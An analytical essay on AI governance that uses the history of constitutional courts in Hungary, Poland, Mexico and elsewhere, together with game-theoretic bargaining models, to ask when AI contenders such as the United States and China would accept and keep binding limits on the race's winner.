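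A coalition of Socialists and Free Democrats won 72% of the seats in 1994. The court struck down parts of its austerity programme the following year, and the coalition complied. It had enough votes to take away the court's powers but did not do so. Neither party had two-thirds of the seats alone, so either could have blocked such a change. Both also had good reason to expect that they would eventually lose power, as they did in 1998.

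Fidesz, by then a conservative party led by Viktor Orbán, won the 2010 election with its Christian Democratic ally, taking 53% of the list vote and 68% of the seats. Until then, a committee with one member from each party in parliament had nominated constitutional judges. The new majority gave itself control of that committee. When the court struck down a retroactive tax on severance pay in October, parliament removed its power to review most questions about taxes and budgets.

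A new constitution followed in 2011, and parliament increased the number of judges from eleven to fifteen. The court still ruled against the government in several important cases in 2012, but by 2013 the governing majority's appointees outnumbered the other judges. In March 2013, an amendment wrote some of the laws the court had rejected into the constitution, where the court could no longer strike them down. It also repealed the rulings the court had made under the old constitution.

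Outside pressure achieved little. The European Union's top court ruled in 2012 that Hungary had broken EU law by suddenly lowering the retirement age of ordinary judges, and Hungary changed the rule, but this did nothing for the constitutional court. Fidesz briefly lost its two-thirds majority after a by-election in 2015 and needed votes from a small green party to elect four judges the next year, but by then it had already chosen most of the others. Biagi (2024), in *Constitutional Courts in Transition*, concludes that the Hungarian and Polish courts stopped restraining the majority in power and began to support it.

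In Poland, by contrast, a military government that faced no free election added a constitutional court to the constitution in 1982, three months after imposing martial law. Lech Garlicki, in the Polish chapter of Pasquino and Billi, explains that General Jaruzelski wanted a separate court to try former officials and regarded the constitutional court as harmless decoration. Parliament could overrule its judgments on legislation by a two-thirds vote, and the Communist Party controlled more than 90% of the members. Yet the court's first judgment, in 1986, annulled a government regulation. The court decided about 25 cases in three years, mostly against the government. After communism fell, the new authorities dismissed every judge on the Supreme Court and reappointed only some of them, but they did not purge the constitutional court, whose record had earned it respect.

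Jaruzelski underestimated how much power he was giving up. In the same collection, Christoph Schoenberger similarly argues that the politicians who created West Germany's constitutional court in 1948 and 1949 had no clear idea how much power it might acquire. Contenders in a new field such as AI could easily make similar mistakes and agree to limits that turn out much stronger or weaker than they expected.

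Poland's constitutional court lost its independence after the election of October 2015, in which the Law and Justice party won 38% of the vote and 51% of the seats. Shortly before the vote, the outgoing majority had elected five judges to the court, including two for seats that would become vacant only after the new parliament had met. This looks more like an attempt to leave friendly judges behind than like insurance. The new parliament elected five judges of its own. The court held that three of the earlier elections were valid, but Poland's president refused to swear those three in, and the government declined to publish some of the court's rulings. By the end of 2016, a judge friendly to the government was president of the court. Law and Justice achieved this through ordinary laws and by ignoring judgments, without ever having enough votes to amend the constitution.

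### Mexico, 1994 to 2025

When Ernesto Zedillo won Mexico's presidency in 1994 with about half the vote, his Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) had governed the country since 1929. There had been an armed uprising that year, the party's original candidate had been murdered, and the opposition was growing. With 60% of the seats in the lower house, the PRI needed opposition votes to change the constitution, and it got them from the conservative National Action Party.

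The resulting reform retired the existing justices and reduced the Supreme Court from 26 members to eleven. It also allowed a third of the members of either house of Congress to challenge a new law, a power useful mainly to an opposition. The PRI limited the risk to itself by requiring eight of the eleven justices to agree before the court could strike down a law in such a case. Three years later the party lost its majority in the lower house, and in 2000 it lost the presidency. The court survived both losses and the PRI's return to the presidency in 2012.

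Mexico's system of appointing judges did not survive the rise of Morena, the party founded by Andrés Manuel López Obrador. In 2023 the Supreme Court struck down his changes to electoral law and his transfer of the National Guard to the army. López Obrador accused judges of protecting corruption and privilege, and proposed that voters elect them. In June 2024 his ally Claudia Sheinbaum won the presidency with about 60% of the vote. Morena's coalition took 73% of the lower house but fell three seats short in the Senate of the two-thirds needed to amend the constitution. Two opposition senators then joined Morena, and a senator from National Action provided the last vote. The amendment to elect judges passed the Senate in September by 86 votes to 41, and a majority of state legislatures ratified it within days.

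Judges went on strike and the American ambassador warned publicly that the reform endangered Mexican democracy, but neither had any effect. In November seven justices were willing to strike down part of the amendment, one fewer than the eight required. The PRI had written the eight-vote requirement while in power, and it helped defeat the court after the party had become a small part of the opposition.

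Mexicans voted for judges on 1 June 2025, with a turnout of about 13%. They elected all nine members of a smaller Supreme Court and about half of the other federal judges. The amendment scheduled elections for the rest in 2027. The new Supreme Court took office in September 2025, and many of its members had ties to the governing party.

Mexico is poor evidence that a motive fades after victory, because Morena did not exist in 1994 and had never agreed to the bargain. It does show that an institution may have to withstand a winner that had no part in creating it. The same could happen to an AI agreement if the eventual leader is a company founded after the others have signed.

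### Which courts fell

The table compares each winner's strength with what happened to the court. It adds South Africa, where the African National Congress (ANC) has dominated politics since the first democratic election in 1994.

| Winner | Share of lower-house seats | Could it amend the constitution alone? | The court afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, Christian Democrats, 1948 | 53% | No | Opened in 1956 |
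| France, Socialists, 1981 | 58% | No | Kept its powers |
| Hungary, Socialists and Free Democrats, 1994 | 72% | Yes, together | Kept its powers |
| South Africa, ANC, 2004 | 70% | Yes | Kept its powers |
| Hungary, Fidesz and its ally, 2010 | 68% | Yes | Remade by 2013 |
| Poland, Law and Justice, 2015 | 51% | No | Captured by the end of 2016 |
| Mexico, Morena's coalition, 2024 | 73% | Just short in the Senate | Replaced in 2025 |

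Amendment rules explain less than Ginsburg's argument suggests. They helped protect the French Council and almost saved the Mexican court. The winner in Poland bypassed them, and the winner in Italy did not need to amend anything. Winners in Hungary and South Africa could have changed the constitution but left strong courts alone.

South Africa is the clearest case of such restraint by a single party. In 1996 its Constitutional Court refused to approve the first draft of the permanent constitution, and the ANC-dominated assembly that had written the draft revised it. In 2002 the court ordered the government to provide a drug that prevents mothers from passing HIV to their babies, despite President Thabo Mbeki's doubts about AIDS science. A draft amendment published in 2005 would have given the government more control over how the courts were run, but ministers withdrew it after judges and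 lawyers protested.

The ANC did not need insurance against losing the next election, but its leaders had rivals inside the party, which forced Mbeki out of the presidency in 2008. An individual leader can want protection even when the party is safe. The court's reputation may also have mattered to a party that had fought for equal rights, and presidents had a large say in choosing the judges. These explanations are hard to separate.

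Seven winners are too few to establish a rule, especially since courts that fall attract far more attention than courts that governments leave alone. Italy is the best evidence that the motive fades, because the same party backed the court before its victory and delayed it afterwards. The most useful comparison for whether an institution survives is between Hungary's 1994 coalition and Fidesz in 2010, which faced the same court under the same amendment rule. Either party in the coalition could withhold its consent, while Fidesz and its ally acted as a single bloc. If this difference mattered, a limit on an AI leader would be safer where the leader still needed the consent of partners who might one day need the limit to protect them.

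## How a race run once differs from repeated elections

Much of the insurance theory implicitly depends on elections being held every few years. Hungary's governing coalition left a strong court alone in the 1990s, and both of its parties had good reason to think they would be in opposition again one day. The winner of the AI race might not face the prospect of losing power.

| Part of the theory | In an election | In the AI race | Where the match is weakest |
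|---|---|---|---|
| Drafters | Parties that must consent to the constitution | Companies and states | Companies answer to governments |
| Election | A known date and a public count | Development of more capable systems | Nobody has agreed where the race ends |
| Office | Limited powers for a few years | Anything from market share to dominance | The winner may never have to leave |
| Loss | A spell in opposition | Anything from lower profits to subjugation | The loser may never compete again |
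| Court | Judges whose orders officials normally obey | A treaty body, shared project or technical control | No authority above the strongest states enforces its decisions |

Three of the five mismatches concern what happens after the result, where Ginsburg's two-stage game is least useful because it ends with a single election.

### Why alternating rivals restrain themselves

Stephenson (2003), in *When the Devil Turns …*, treats an independent court as a way for parties that keep competing to enforce restraint on each other. The party in office accepts unwelcome rulings because it expects its rival to do the same later. If it ignored the court, it would get its way now but eventually face a government with no reason to hold back. Rasmusen and Ramseyer (2001), in *When are Judges and Bureaucrats Left Independent?*, build a similar "alternating-parties" explanation on the theory of repeated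 games and apply it to Japan and the United States.

In Stephenson's model, support for the court lasts only if politics is competitive enough, the court's doctrine is moderate enough, and the parties are both sufficiently risk averse and sufficiently forward-looking. A simplified calculation, separate from his own equations, shows how these conditions work together. Suppose that obeying the court costs the party in office 10 units each term and saves the party in opposition 40. For a party that wins each election with probability *p*, mutual restraint is worth, in each future term,

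return = 40 × (1 − *p*) − 10 × *p*.

At even odds the return is 15. A party that breaks the court gains 10 now and gives up this return in every later term. Let *w* be the weight it puts on the next term compared with the present one, with the term after that weighted *w*², and so on. Adding up all the later terms, the party obeys the court only if

*w* ≥ 10 ÷ (10 + return).

| Favourite's chance of winning each election | Return per future term | Weight needed on the next term |
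|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 10 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 5 | 0.67 |
| 75% | 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0 | No weight below 1 is enough |

The table shows that evenly matched parties can be fairly short-sighted and still respect the court, while a strong favourite has to care a great deal about the distant future to do so.

Moderation matters because when a court leans towards one side, the other side loses more by obeying it. If obeying meant losing 25 instead of 10, even a party with a 50% chance of winning would need a weight of 0.77.

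Risk aversion explains why restraint can save the loser more than it costs the winner, since a risk-averse party minds an extreme defeat more than it enjoys an extreme victory. If restraint cost the winner 20 and saved the loser exactly 20, the return at even odds would be zero and neither party would bother. Ginsburg could do without risk aversion because he asked whether one party with poor odds would want a court. Stephenson needs both rivals to want it, including the one with the better odds. (Restraint can also save more than it costs when the winner's abuses destroy things, as when it jails people whose talents the country could use.)

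Stephenson reports that a preliminary test confirmed his main hypotheses. The test covered 159 countries, according to *Judicial Independence across Democratic Regimes*. A sample that large must include many autocracies, and comparing countries with each other can't show that repeated competition caused the restraint.

### When the first winner never competes again

If the AI race has one round and the winner keeps its position for good, the weight on the next contest is zero. The winner gains 10 by escaping the limits and loses nothing later, so mutual restraint breaks down whatever the odds were at the start.

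Contenders that may lose a race run once still have a motive to sign a binding agreement, because Ginsburg's inequality includes only uncertainty about the next election and no later elections. But they lack a reason to trust the protection it offers. *Judicial Independence across Democratic Regimes* raises this objection to the insurance theory in general, arguing that the theory does not explain why anyone would trust the next government to keep supporting the court unless politicians expect to be around for a long time.

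Stephenson's conditions apply differently to a race run once. Competition ends when someone wins. Risk aversion makes contenders more willing to sign, but it doesn't keep the winner loyal, because the winner no longer risks losing. A moderate institution helps both before and after the result, since a winner has less to gain from escaping a mild limit, though it still has something to gain. Patience may even make the winner less loyal. A patient political party expects to need the court one day, but a permanent winner never will, so the more it cares about the future, the more it resents a limit that would leave it worse off every year.

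All this assumes that victory is permanent, which may be wrong. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks) would give a decisive military advantage only if it increased military power extremely rapidly and defeated nuclear deterrence. The increase would have to be rapid because rivals could match a gradual improvement with projects of their own.

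In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI would let a state disarm a nuclear rival. The attacker would have to destroy the rival's nuclear weapons with a plan it had never tested in real conditions, while the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or deliver them by other means. Fearon thinks even a state with an enormous economic lead could not safely invade a nuclear power. If he is right, the United States and China would still have to deal with each other after one had pulled ahead, and some of Stephenson's logic would apply, although a losing company would have no such deterrent.

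The calculation can also cover cases where another contest is possible but not certain. Suppose contenders would give another contest a weight of 0.9 if it were certain, but think there is only a 50% chance that the first victory leaves room for one. The weight then falls to 0.45. According to the table, that is enough to sustain restraint between equally matched contenders, but not when one side would win 60% of the contests.

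The contenders must also be unsure which contest is the last. If everyone knew that a particular system would decide the race, its developer would have no reason for restraint afterwards. The winner of the previous contest would foresee this and stop holding back too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier contest. Uncertainty about the end prevents this, but a developer that sees a breakthrough in its own laboratory may learn that the end is near before anyone else does.

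### Companies inside states

A company that wins the AI race may not keep what it wins. Its government could nationalise it, seize its computers, forbid it to sell its best system or demand that system for the armed forces. If a company has a 60% chance of finishing first and a 50% chance of staying in control if it does, it has only a 30% chance of doing both. It therefore has more reason to want limits than its technical position suggests. But a pact with other companies wouldn't be enough, because the limits would have to bind its own government.

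A developer could also sincerely ask for limits while its government wanted none, because the two have different odds of winning. Imagine five equally good developers, four American and one Chinese. Each has an 80% chance of losing, so with a loss of 40 and a premium of 10, each has an expected loss of 32 and would sign. The United States has an 80% chance that one of its companies will win, so its expected loss is only 8 and it would refuse.

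That example assumes that a state wins whenever one of its companies does. But Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to overpower foreign armies would also give its controllers unprecedented power at home, which they think is probably incompatible with democratic checks and balances. Legislators and officials outside the project could then lose even if their country won. This gives them their own insurance motive, and legislators, unlike foreign rivals, can pass laws while the race is still open.

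Agreements between companies also depend on what governments tolerate. Competition law may forbid rivals to agree to hold back products, and a government can order a company to break an agreement. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. It would enforce standards, such as watermarks or distinct hardware, that let outsiders tell military AI from civilian AI. They argue that companies would join to earn more from government customers and to avoid exclusion from lucrative markets. This is a plausible way to get companies and states to sign together, but making military systems recognisable would not by itself restrain whoever builds the best ones.

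### A premium paid in speed

Limits on AI development, such as long tests before release or a cap on computing power, may well slow the company that accepts them, whereas agreeing to a constitutional court hardly slows a party's election campaign. A company that signs to protect itself in case it loses would then make part of the sacrifice before the race is over, and signing would change the odds of winning.

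Suppose a contender would lose 40 units if it lost the race, and an institution would prevent 60% of that loss, leaving 16, for a premium of 10. A contender with even odds expects to lose 20 without the deal and 18 with it (half of 16, plus 10), so it signs. If complying would cut its chance of winning to 35%, its expected loss with the deal rises to 20.4 and it refuses. Better protection makes this drop in odds matter less. If the institution prevented all of the harm, the contender would lose only the premium whether or not it won the race, so it would sign even if complying reduced its chance of winning.

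Slowing all the signatories equally would leave the odds between them unchanged, but it would help anyone who had not signed. Contenders could instead agree to limits that take effect only once somebody has won. Such limits would barely slow the contenders, so they should be easier to accept. However, they would be untested when they took effect, and they would not prevent accidents during the race. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security.

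### Secret odds

Polls and past results give rival parties a similar picture of their chances, though not always an accurate one. Ramseyer and Rasmusen note that Japan's ruling party was surprised to lose power in 1993, after brinkmanship between its factions. AI contenders have much less information, because each knows its own unreleased systems but can only guess at the others'. If two rivals each believe they have an 80% chance of winning, both will refuse the insurance of binding institutions, although at least one must be badly wrong.

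Secrecy also makes a contender's offer to sign an agreement hard to interpret. The problem resembles adverse selection in insurance, where people who know they are bad risks tend to be the most eager buyers. A contender may avoid asking for limits because asking could reveal that it is behind, while refusing them could reveal that it is ahead. A contender with a secret breakthrough might even sign to hide it, planning to escape the limits later.

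Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the same collection, argues that the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before AI reaches human-level generality, when states may misjudge each other's capabilities and intentions. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Transparency would correct false optimism, and two rivals that learned they were level might both agree to binding institutions, but it would also show a real leader that it no longer needed them.

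### How bad losing would be

A party that loses an election is normally out of office for a few years, but a contender that loses the AI race could face anything from lower profits to foreign domination. Most contenders probably don't know which to expect. If a contender thinks defeat has a 90% chance of causing a loss of 5 units and a 10% chance of causing a loss of 400, its average loss from defeat is 44.5, of which 40 comes from the unlikely disaster. Two contenders with the same odds of winning may therefore disagree about signing a binding agreement just because only one of them takes the worst case seriously.

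An institution is likely to help least in the worst case. Epperly and Zeng's formula treats the severity of a loss and the protection a court gives as independent, but in the AI race protection may fall as severity rises. A lead large enough to let the winner subjugate its rivals is probably large enough to let it ignore an inspectorate. A contender might therefore want protection most when it expects the institution to fail, and the rational response may then be to put its resources into winning.

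### Moral hazard

Insurance can make people less careful because they no longer bear the full cost of a loss. Economists call this moral hazard. A party that knows a court will protect it in opposition has a little less reason to fight for office, and voters are worse off if it campaigns half-heartedly or stops looking for better policies.

In the AI race, the same weakening of effort might be welcome. Suppose again that winning is worth 40 units more than losing. A shortcut in safety testing that raises a developer's chance of winning by five percentage points is then worth 2 units to the developer. Now suppose an institution prevents 30 of the loser's 40 units of harm but leaves each side 10 units worse off. Winning is then worth only 10 units more than losing, and the same shortcut is worth 0.5. If the shortcut also carries a risk of accident with an expected loss to the developer of 1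 unit, the developer takes it only if there is no institution.

This benefit matters most when everyone could lose. An election always leaves some party in office, whereas a race to superintelligence might end with nobody in control of the result. Katzke and Futerman argue that competitive pressure raises this risk by pushing states to build such systems before they can adequately control them. But slower progress would also delay medical advances and perhaps give a reckless contender outside the agreement a better chance of winning. The case for weaker effort therefore depends on how dangerous the race is and who has signed the agreement.

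Courts can also create a moral hazard that would make the race more dangerous. Fox and Stephenson (2011), in *Judicial Review as a Response to Political Posturing*, model leaders who enact bold but ill-advised policies to impress voters. Judicial review may encourage such policies, because courts rescue leaders from the consequences, but it may also discourage them by alerting voters that the government acted without justification. Ward and Gabel, in *Judicial Review Timing and Legislative Posturing*, describe a moral hazard in which legislators pass an irresponsible law to win votes and rely on judges to overturn it before it takes effect.

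An AI developer might similarly rush a system to completion and leave an inspectorate to find the faults, because the inspectorate would catch mistakes before they did harm. Reducing what a developer loses by coming second affects a different incentive, so a single agreement could make developers less desperate to win but more careless about what they submit for inspection. Publishing failed inspections might help, for the reason Fox and Stephenson give, if customers or voters punished the developer.

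### Who is insured

The people who write a constitution insure themselves first, and in Ginsburg's account they need not care about anyone else. Political parties at least need votes in the next election. AI contenders need customers, investors and, in some countries, voters, but a smaller state has no comparable influence over them.

A bargain among contenders could therefore leave out most of the world. The United States and China might promise never to use AI against each other's territory while remaining free to use it against their neighbours. Leading companies might divide the market among themselves and present the arrangement as a safety measure. A treaty that protected China from an American victory would not help Americans who feared their own government. Some proposals name outsiders as beneficiaries. Under the Windfall Clause, for example, AI companies would pledge to share extreme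 profits. But the insurance motive gives contenders little reason to adopt such proposals.

Outsiders may still gain by accident. Politicians who don't know whether they will govern are behind something like a veil of ignorance, so they have reason to write rules that protect whoever turns out to be weak. In Hungary, the parties negotiating in 1989 gave everyone the right to challenge a law, including millions who had no seat at the talks. Italy's parties argued about the constitutional court largely with each other in mind, but its first judgment protected people who had handed out leaflets without police permission.

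Uncertainty about who will win can motivate contenders to protect outsiders when they could become outsiders themselves. A company among ten might lose and become an ordinary customer of the winner, so it has reason to protect customers. But the United States and China face no risk of becoming small states, so they can write a treaty that names the two of them as its beneficiaries. This gets easier as the race narrows to two known rivals.

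Outsiders must also be able to invoke the rules before people who do not depend on the winner. Japan's constitution says that all judges are independent, which should protect anyone who sues the government. But Ramseyer and Rasmusen, who followed the careers of about 400 lower-court judges, found that those who often issued orders against the national government later received worse posts, such as in provincial branch offices. So did judges who rejected electoral maps that favoured the ruling party. A general rule is of limited use to outsiders if ruling in their favour can harm a judge's career.

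Some limits protect outsiders whatever the contenders intend. If the United States and China stop each other from building a system that might escape human control, people in Kenya are safer too, because neither government could keep that safety to itself. However, the contenders can share among themselves any profits, medicines and military protection that AI brings, and exclude everyone else.

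## How the gains from a deal shrink as one side pulls ahead

In the earlier examples, a binding agreement had fixed terms, and a contender with good enough odds of winning refused to sign. But contenders can also bargain over the terms. A leader that rejects an equal share of what AI brings might accept 70%, and its rival might prefer a certain 30% to a small chance of everything. A deal is possible if the smallest shares the two sides would accept add up to less than 100%.

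Sharing can make both sides better off even when it adds nothing to the total. Suppose two people, A and B, face two equally likely outcomes. In one, A receives 100 units and B receives 25. In the other, the amounts are reversed. Each values an amount at its square root, so extra units matter less to someone who already has many. The gamble is worth half of 10 plus half of 5, or 7.5, to each. If they agree to split the 125 units equally whatever happens, each gets 62.5, which is worth about 7.9.

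A guaranteed 56.25 units would also be worth 7.5, so 56.25 is each person's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount they value exactly as much as the gamble. The two certainty equivalents add up to 112.5 of the 125 units. The remaining 12.5 units are the surplus, or the room for a deal.

The two-person example comes from *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a paper by Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI. Moorhouse then applies the same reasoning to the United States and China.

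### A race for 10,000 units

In Moorhouse's model, one of the two powers will gain a decisive strategic advantage unless they agree to share. The winner of the race controls 10,000 units of resources and the loser keeps 1. The United States wins with probability *p*, China wins otherwise, and both sides agree on *p*.

Both sides value resources at the base-10 logarithm of the amount. One unit is worth 0, 10 units are worth 1, 100 are worth 2, and 10,000 are worth 4. Growing from 1 unit to 10 is therefore worth as much as growing from 1,000 to 10,000.

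Without a deal, the race is worth *p* × 4 + (1 − *p*) × 0, or 4*p*, to the United States. A guaranteed amount is worth the same if its logarithm is 4*p*, so the American certainty equivalent is 10^(4*p*). The Chinese one is 10^(4(1 − *p*)) by the same reasoning. Subtracting both from the prize gives

surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4*p*) − 10^(4(1 − *p*)).

At even odds, each side's certainty equivalent is 10², or 100 units. Each side would therefore accept anything above 1% of the prize, even though its average payoff from racing would be about half.

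| US chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

The surplus from a deal shrinks slowly at first. An 80% to 20% lead in the chance of winning removes only about a seventh of it, but more than half of what remains disappears as the leader's chance rises from 80% to 95%. Some deal is possible at almost any odds, though the terms become very lopsided. If the United States had a 99% chance of winning, it would insist on at least 91% of the prize, while China would settle for about 0.01%.

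An even split gives each side 5,000 units, worth about 3.7. The United States accepts this split if 4*p* is no more than 3.7, which means its chance of winning is no more than about 92%. China likewise accepts it unless its own chance is above about 92%.

The difference between an even split and a flexible one matters because power is hard to divide into exact percentages. A treaty body might give each state one vote and a veto, which is roughly an even split. If the states could agree only on a split like that, a leader with a 92% chance of winning would refuse, even though a larger share of power could still have persuaded it.

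Monitoring and other requirements of a deal also reduce its gains. If the reduction came to 2,000 units, no terms would satisfy both sides once the leader's chance of winning passed about 98%.

Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill made a simpler version of the argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that a guaranteed 20% of power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of controlling everything, and that a leader should likewise prefer 80% of a very large prize to an 80% chance of all of it. The same preference holds in the model, where a leader with an 80% chance of winning values the race at only 1,585 units, about a fifth of the 8,000 it would get from a proportional share.

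### Why waiting is costly

Moorhouse argues that both sides should want to sign as early as possible, even if one is already well ahead. He assumes that they have the same information and use it rationally. This makes their estimate of America's chance of winning a martingale, meaning that it may rise or fall next year, but the average of its possible future values equals its value today. If they expected it to rise, they would already have raised it.

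Suppose America's chance of winning is 80% today, and next year's news will move it to either 65% or 95%, with equal probability. A fall to 65% would raise the surplus from 8,409 to 9,577, while a rise to 95% would cut it to 3,688. The average of the two is about 6,630, so waiting for the news would reduce the expected surplus by roughly 1,780 units. Waiting reduces it from any starting point, because a step away from even odds always lowers the surplus by more than an equal step towards them raises it.

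The leader may still gain by delaying a deal. If each side receives its certainty equivalent plus half the surplus whenever they sign, signing today would give the United States 5,789 units and China 4,211. If they waited, the United States would get 5,187 after bad news or 8,154 after good news, an average of about 6,670. China would average about 3,330.

China can solve this by offering better terms now. If the two sides sign today, with 3,330 units for China and 6,670 for the other side, each gets the average of what it would have received by waiting, without the risk. Both are risk averse, so both prefer to sign. China gets about 880 units less than it would from an even division of today's surplus, but it avoids the risk of getting only 1,846.

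Moorhouse makes the same point with the Coase theorem, which holds that parties who can bargain freely will reach the outcome that leaves the most to divide. He also argues that the laggard should not stall in the hope that the odds swing back. They may well do so, but on average the laggard's terms get worse with delay.

This argument is weaker if the leader has private information. Suppose the United States has unreleased results showing that its chance of winning is really 95%, while China still believes it is 80%. The United States then expects to get 8,154 units next year, so it will refuse 6,670 today. China has no reason to offer more unless it learns about the results. The calculation also assumes that the winner would honour the deal. *Law-Following AI 3*, an earlier post about two leading nations splitting the economic gains from AI, describes how hard it is to make such promises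 credible.

### How much depends on risk aversion

Logarithmic utility makes both sides very afraid of losing. Economists measure this fear with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which describes how quickly extra resources lose value as a party gets richer. Logarithmic utility has a coefficient of 1, so doubling a party's resources halves the value it puts on one more unit. Square-root utility has a coefficient of 0.5, so the same doubling lowers that value by only about 29%.

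With square-root utility, winning has a utility of 100 and losing has a utility of 1, so a side with probability *p* of winning gets an expected utility of 1 + 99*p* from racing. Squaring this gives the smallest guaranteed number of units that the side would accept instead of racing. At even odds, each side would accept 50.5², or about 2,550 units, which leaves a surplus of about 4,900 from the total of 10,000. When the leader has a 90% chance of winning, it would accept 8,118 units and the laggard would accept 119, which leaves a surplus of 1,763.

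| Coefficient of risk aversion | Surplus at 50% | Surplus at 90% | Favourite accepts an even split up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | None | None | 50% |
| 0.5 (square root) | 4,900 | 1,763 | 70% |
| 1 (logarithm) | 9,800 | 6,016 | 92% |
| 1.4 | 9,989 | 9,809 | 99% |

If neither side is risk-averse, each values the race at its average payoff. Those two averages always add up to the whole prize, so a deal creates no surplus, whatever the odds.

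The last row uses a coefficient that US federal guidelines assume for cost-benefit analysis, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. If contenders were that cautious, they would accept an even split almost until the end of the race. But the guidelines describe how ordinary people value money, which may be a poor guide to how governments value power.

Companies are probably less risk averse than governments. An investor who worries that one AI company will lose can buy shares in its rivals, so shareholders may be happy for each company to gamble on winning. A government can't spread its risk this way, and losing might mean subjugation. A ruler who cares mostly about being first might still prefer the gamble to any deal.

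A deal can produce a surplus even if only one side is risk-averse, but the size of the surplus depends on which side it is. Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of winning. If only the leader is risk-averse, with logarithmic utility, the surplus is about 5,000 units. If only the laggard is, the surplus is about 1,000, because the leader won't accept less than 9,000. Moorhouse gives a related example in which two people expect a windfall of unknown size, and the one who doesn't mind risk insures the other in return for a larger average share.

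The result also depends on how much the loser keeps. If the loser kept 100 units instead of 1, the surplus under logarithmic utility would fall from 6,016 to about 3,530 when the leader has a 90% chance of winning, and the leader would reject an even split once its chance passed about 85%. When contenders expect defeat to be mild, they therefore have less to gain from a deal, and the leader stops wanting equal terms at a smaller lead.

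### Why Ginsburg could do without risk aversion

In Moorhouse's model, the surplus from a deal disappears without risk aversion, but Ginsburg says his theory does not require risk aversion. Both can be right because they describe different gains.

A deal in Moorhouse's model only divides a fixed prize. Suppose two parties with no risk aversion compete for four years in office, and one has a one-in-four chance of winning. That party expects one year on average and its rival expects three. An agreement that guaranteed them those same amounts would leave their averages unchanged, so neither would have a reason to negotiate.

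Ginsburg's court stops the winner from doing certain things to the loser, rather than dividing a prize in this way. The loser may gain much more from these limits than the winner gives up. In the earlier example, the court saved the loser 40 units, while the winner gave up only 10. Such limits increase the total, so even parties with no risk aversion can gain from them.

A change to Moorhouse's model shows how the two kinds of gain differ. Suppose neither side is risk averse, but racing wastes 2,000 of the 10,000 units, perhaps through duplicated work or sabotage. The two certainty equivalents then add up to about 8,000, so a deal that prevents the waste leaves a surplus of about 2,000, whether the odds are even or one side has a 99% chance of winning.

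The gains from sharing risk therefore shrink as a leader emerges, but the gains from avoiding waste don't necessarily shrink. The greatest waste would be a catastrophe that destroyed every contender. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this as a danger that AI companies share.

### When both sides expect to win

Moorhouse assumes that the two sides agree on the odds. If each side instead put its own chance of winning at 95%, each would want at least 6,310 units of the 10,000-unit prize, so no deal could satisfy both.

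With logarithmic utility, milder overconfidence is less of an obstacle to a deal. Two sides that each believe they have an 80% chance of winning would each accept as little as 1,585 units, which leaves plenty of room to agree. A deal stays possible until each side puts its own chance above 92%. With square-root utility the limit is 70%, and without risk aversion any overconfidence rules out a deal. Unless contenders are very afraid of losing, ordinary optimism may be enough to prevent an agreement.

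Part of this optimism may come from confusing the chance of finishing first with the chance of gaining control as a result. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that even the first state to build artificial general intelligence may be less likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage than it seems. A government could be right that it will finish first and still overestimate how much it will control afterwards. It would then demand too large a share in a negotiation.

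The model assumes that one side is certain to become dominant. Suppose instead that half the time neither does, and each ends up with 5,000 units even without a deal. The other half of the time, the leader has a 90% chance of winning. With logarithmic utility, the surplus from a deal then falls from 6,016 to about 5,430, because there is less risk to insure against.

Even when one side is ahead, doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence may make it easier to agree on a pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard that can each race to build it or stop. When both are confident that someone can build it, and neither sees catastrophe as bad enough to stop racing, the frontrunner becomes self-assured and the laggard desperate. Moderate uncertainty widens the range of conditions in which both would pause, because neither is sure that racing could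 succeed.

### Whether early terms are fairer

The economist John Harsanyi (1955) and the philosopher John Rawls (1971) developed the idea of a veil of ignorance. They imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing which position in it they would occupy.

Harsanyi argued that such people would maximise their average prospects and therefore agree on the arrangement with the highest weighted sum of everyone's welfare. Rawls thought they would be more cautious and choose the arrangement that is best for whoever ends up worst off.

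Forethought's paper suggests that in an even race, where neither side knows who will win, each wants terms it could accept if it lost. Once they know who is stronger, the terms depend mostly on what each could get without a deal.

The model can show how much fairness is at stake. If the two sides sign at even odds and split everything equally, the welfare of the two adds up to 7.4 on the logarithmic scale. If they sign when one has a 95% chance, and divide the surplus equally, the leader gets 8,154 units and the laggard 1,846. The sum is then about 7.2, compared with 4 if they never sign. By Harsanyi's standard, waiting does little harm as long as the two sides eventually reach a deal. By Rawls's standard it does a lot, because the worse-off side gets 1,846 units instead of 5,000. (Harsanyi's standard also requires adding up the welfare of different parties, and philosophers dispute whether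 this makes sense.)

The analogy is weakest where the contenders already know much about themselves. Moorhouse acknowledges that the veil is only partial. The United States and China each know which country they are, what chips and factories they have, and roughly how far ahead or behind they seem to be, so each can press for rules that suit its strengths. They also know that neither will become a small country outside the deal.

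Within a country, more people may be uncertain about who will come out ahead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that almost all Americans might now agree that no small group should be able to seize complete control of their government. As it becomes clearer who stands to gain that much power from AI, those people will work harder to keep their advantage, and restrictions on seizing control may come too late.

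Moorhouse also thinks early deals would be good for the world because they would leave power less concentrated. A single ruler could impose narrow values on everyone, with nowhere to escape to. With two systems, people could compare them and the systems could compete. People with different moral views could also give way on what matters less to them in return for what matters more. But two armed systems could fight, and his model doesn't include any downside of keeping both.

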